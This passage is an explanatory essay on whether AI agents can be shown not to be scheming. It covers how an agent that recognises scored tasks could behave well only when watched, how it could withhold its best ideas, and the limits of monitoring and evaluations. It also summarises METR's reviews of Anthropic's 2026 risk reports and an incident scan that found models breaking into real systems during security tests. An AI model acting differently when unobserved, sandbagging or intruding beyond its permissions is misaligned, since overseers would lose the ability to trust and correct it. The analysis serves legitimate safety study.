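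Better reviewers can't solve the problem of scheming, where an agent behaves well whenever it expects someone to score its work and pursues other aims when it doesn't. If a scheming agent always recognises the scored tasks, its record will be as clean as an honest agent's. Because both agents are equally likely to produce a clean record, it can't help tell them apart. Someone who began by thinking there was a 10% chance that an agent was scheming should still think so after a million perfect results.

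An agent's results on scored tasks give some evidence of how it behaves on unscored work if it sometimes mistakes scored tasks for unscored ones. If it does this for a share u of n scored tasks, and all n results are clean, its highest plausible rate of misbehaviour on unscored work is about 3 ÷ (n × u). With 10,000 clean results and u at 1%, that limit is 3%, compared with 0.03% for an agent that doesn't distinguish between scored and unscored tasks. Developers don't know u, and it may fall as models become more capable.

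Developers can make u larger by scoring a random share of real work after the agent has finished it. But an agent might misbehave only when it has a real opportunity to gain power, and a safe test can't offer one. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the behavioural record, such as from the model's internal workings. Strong checks on the output also help, since a computer-verified proof is valid whatever its author's motives. Carlsmith thinks getting good research from scheming agents would probably require output checks this strong, and considers the prospect "quite scary". An agent could also withhold its best ideas, and checking the work it delivers won't reveal them.

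### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's latest safety assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, relies partly on the track record of earlier models to argue that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. It also cites tests of the current models and argues that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, the report counts the absence of observed misalignment as evidence of safety because the models probably cannot hide it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

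METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

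Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from current models, but that reason will not hold if models keep improving. It is also a weak argument for the plan to automate alignment research, which needs agents as good as top human researchers. Carlsmith expects models to reach that level before, or at the same time as, they become able to escape human control. There may therefore be a period when agents can help with the research but are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, though nobody knows how long it would last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

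The behavioural evidence has known gaps. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, had already warned that such recognition could weaken alignment tests, and noted misbehaviour the tests had missed. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

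Reviewers can also overlook misbehaviour that is on record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident there. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is reassuring about break-ins, which leave traces such as web addresses, but a subtly misleading research result would leave no such trace.

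Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. The October review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and no outcome has yet shown how good METR is at recognising a dangerous model.
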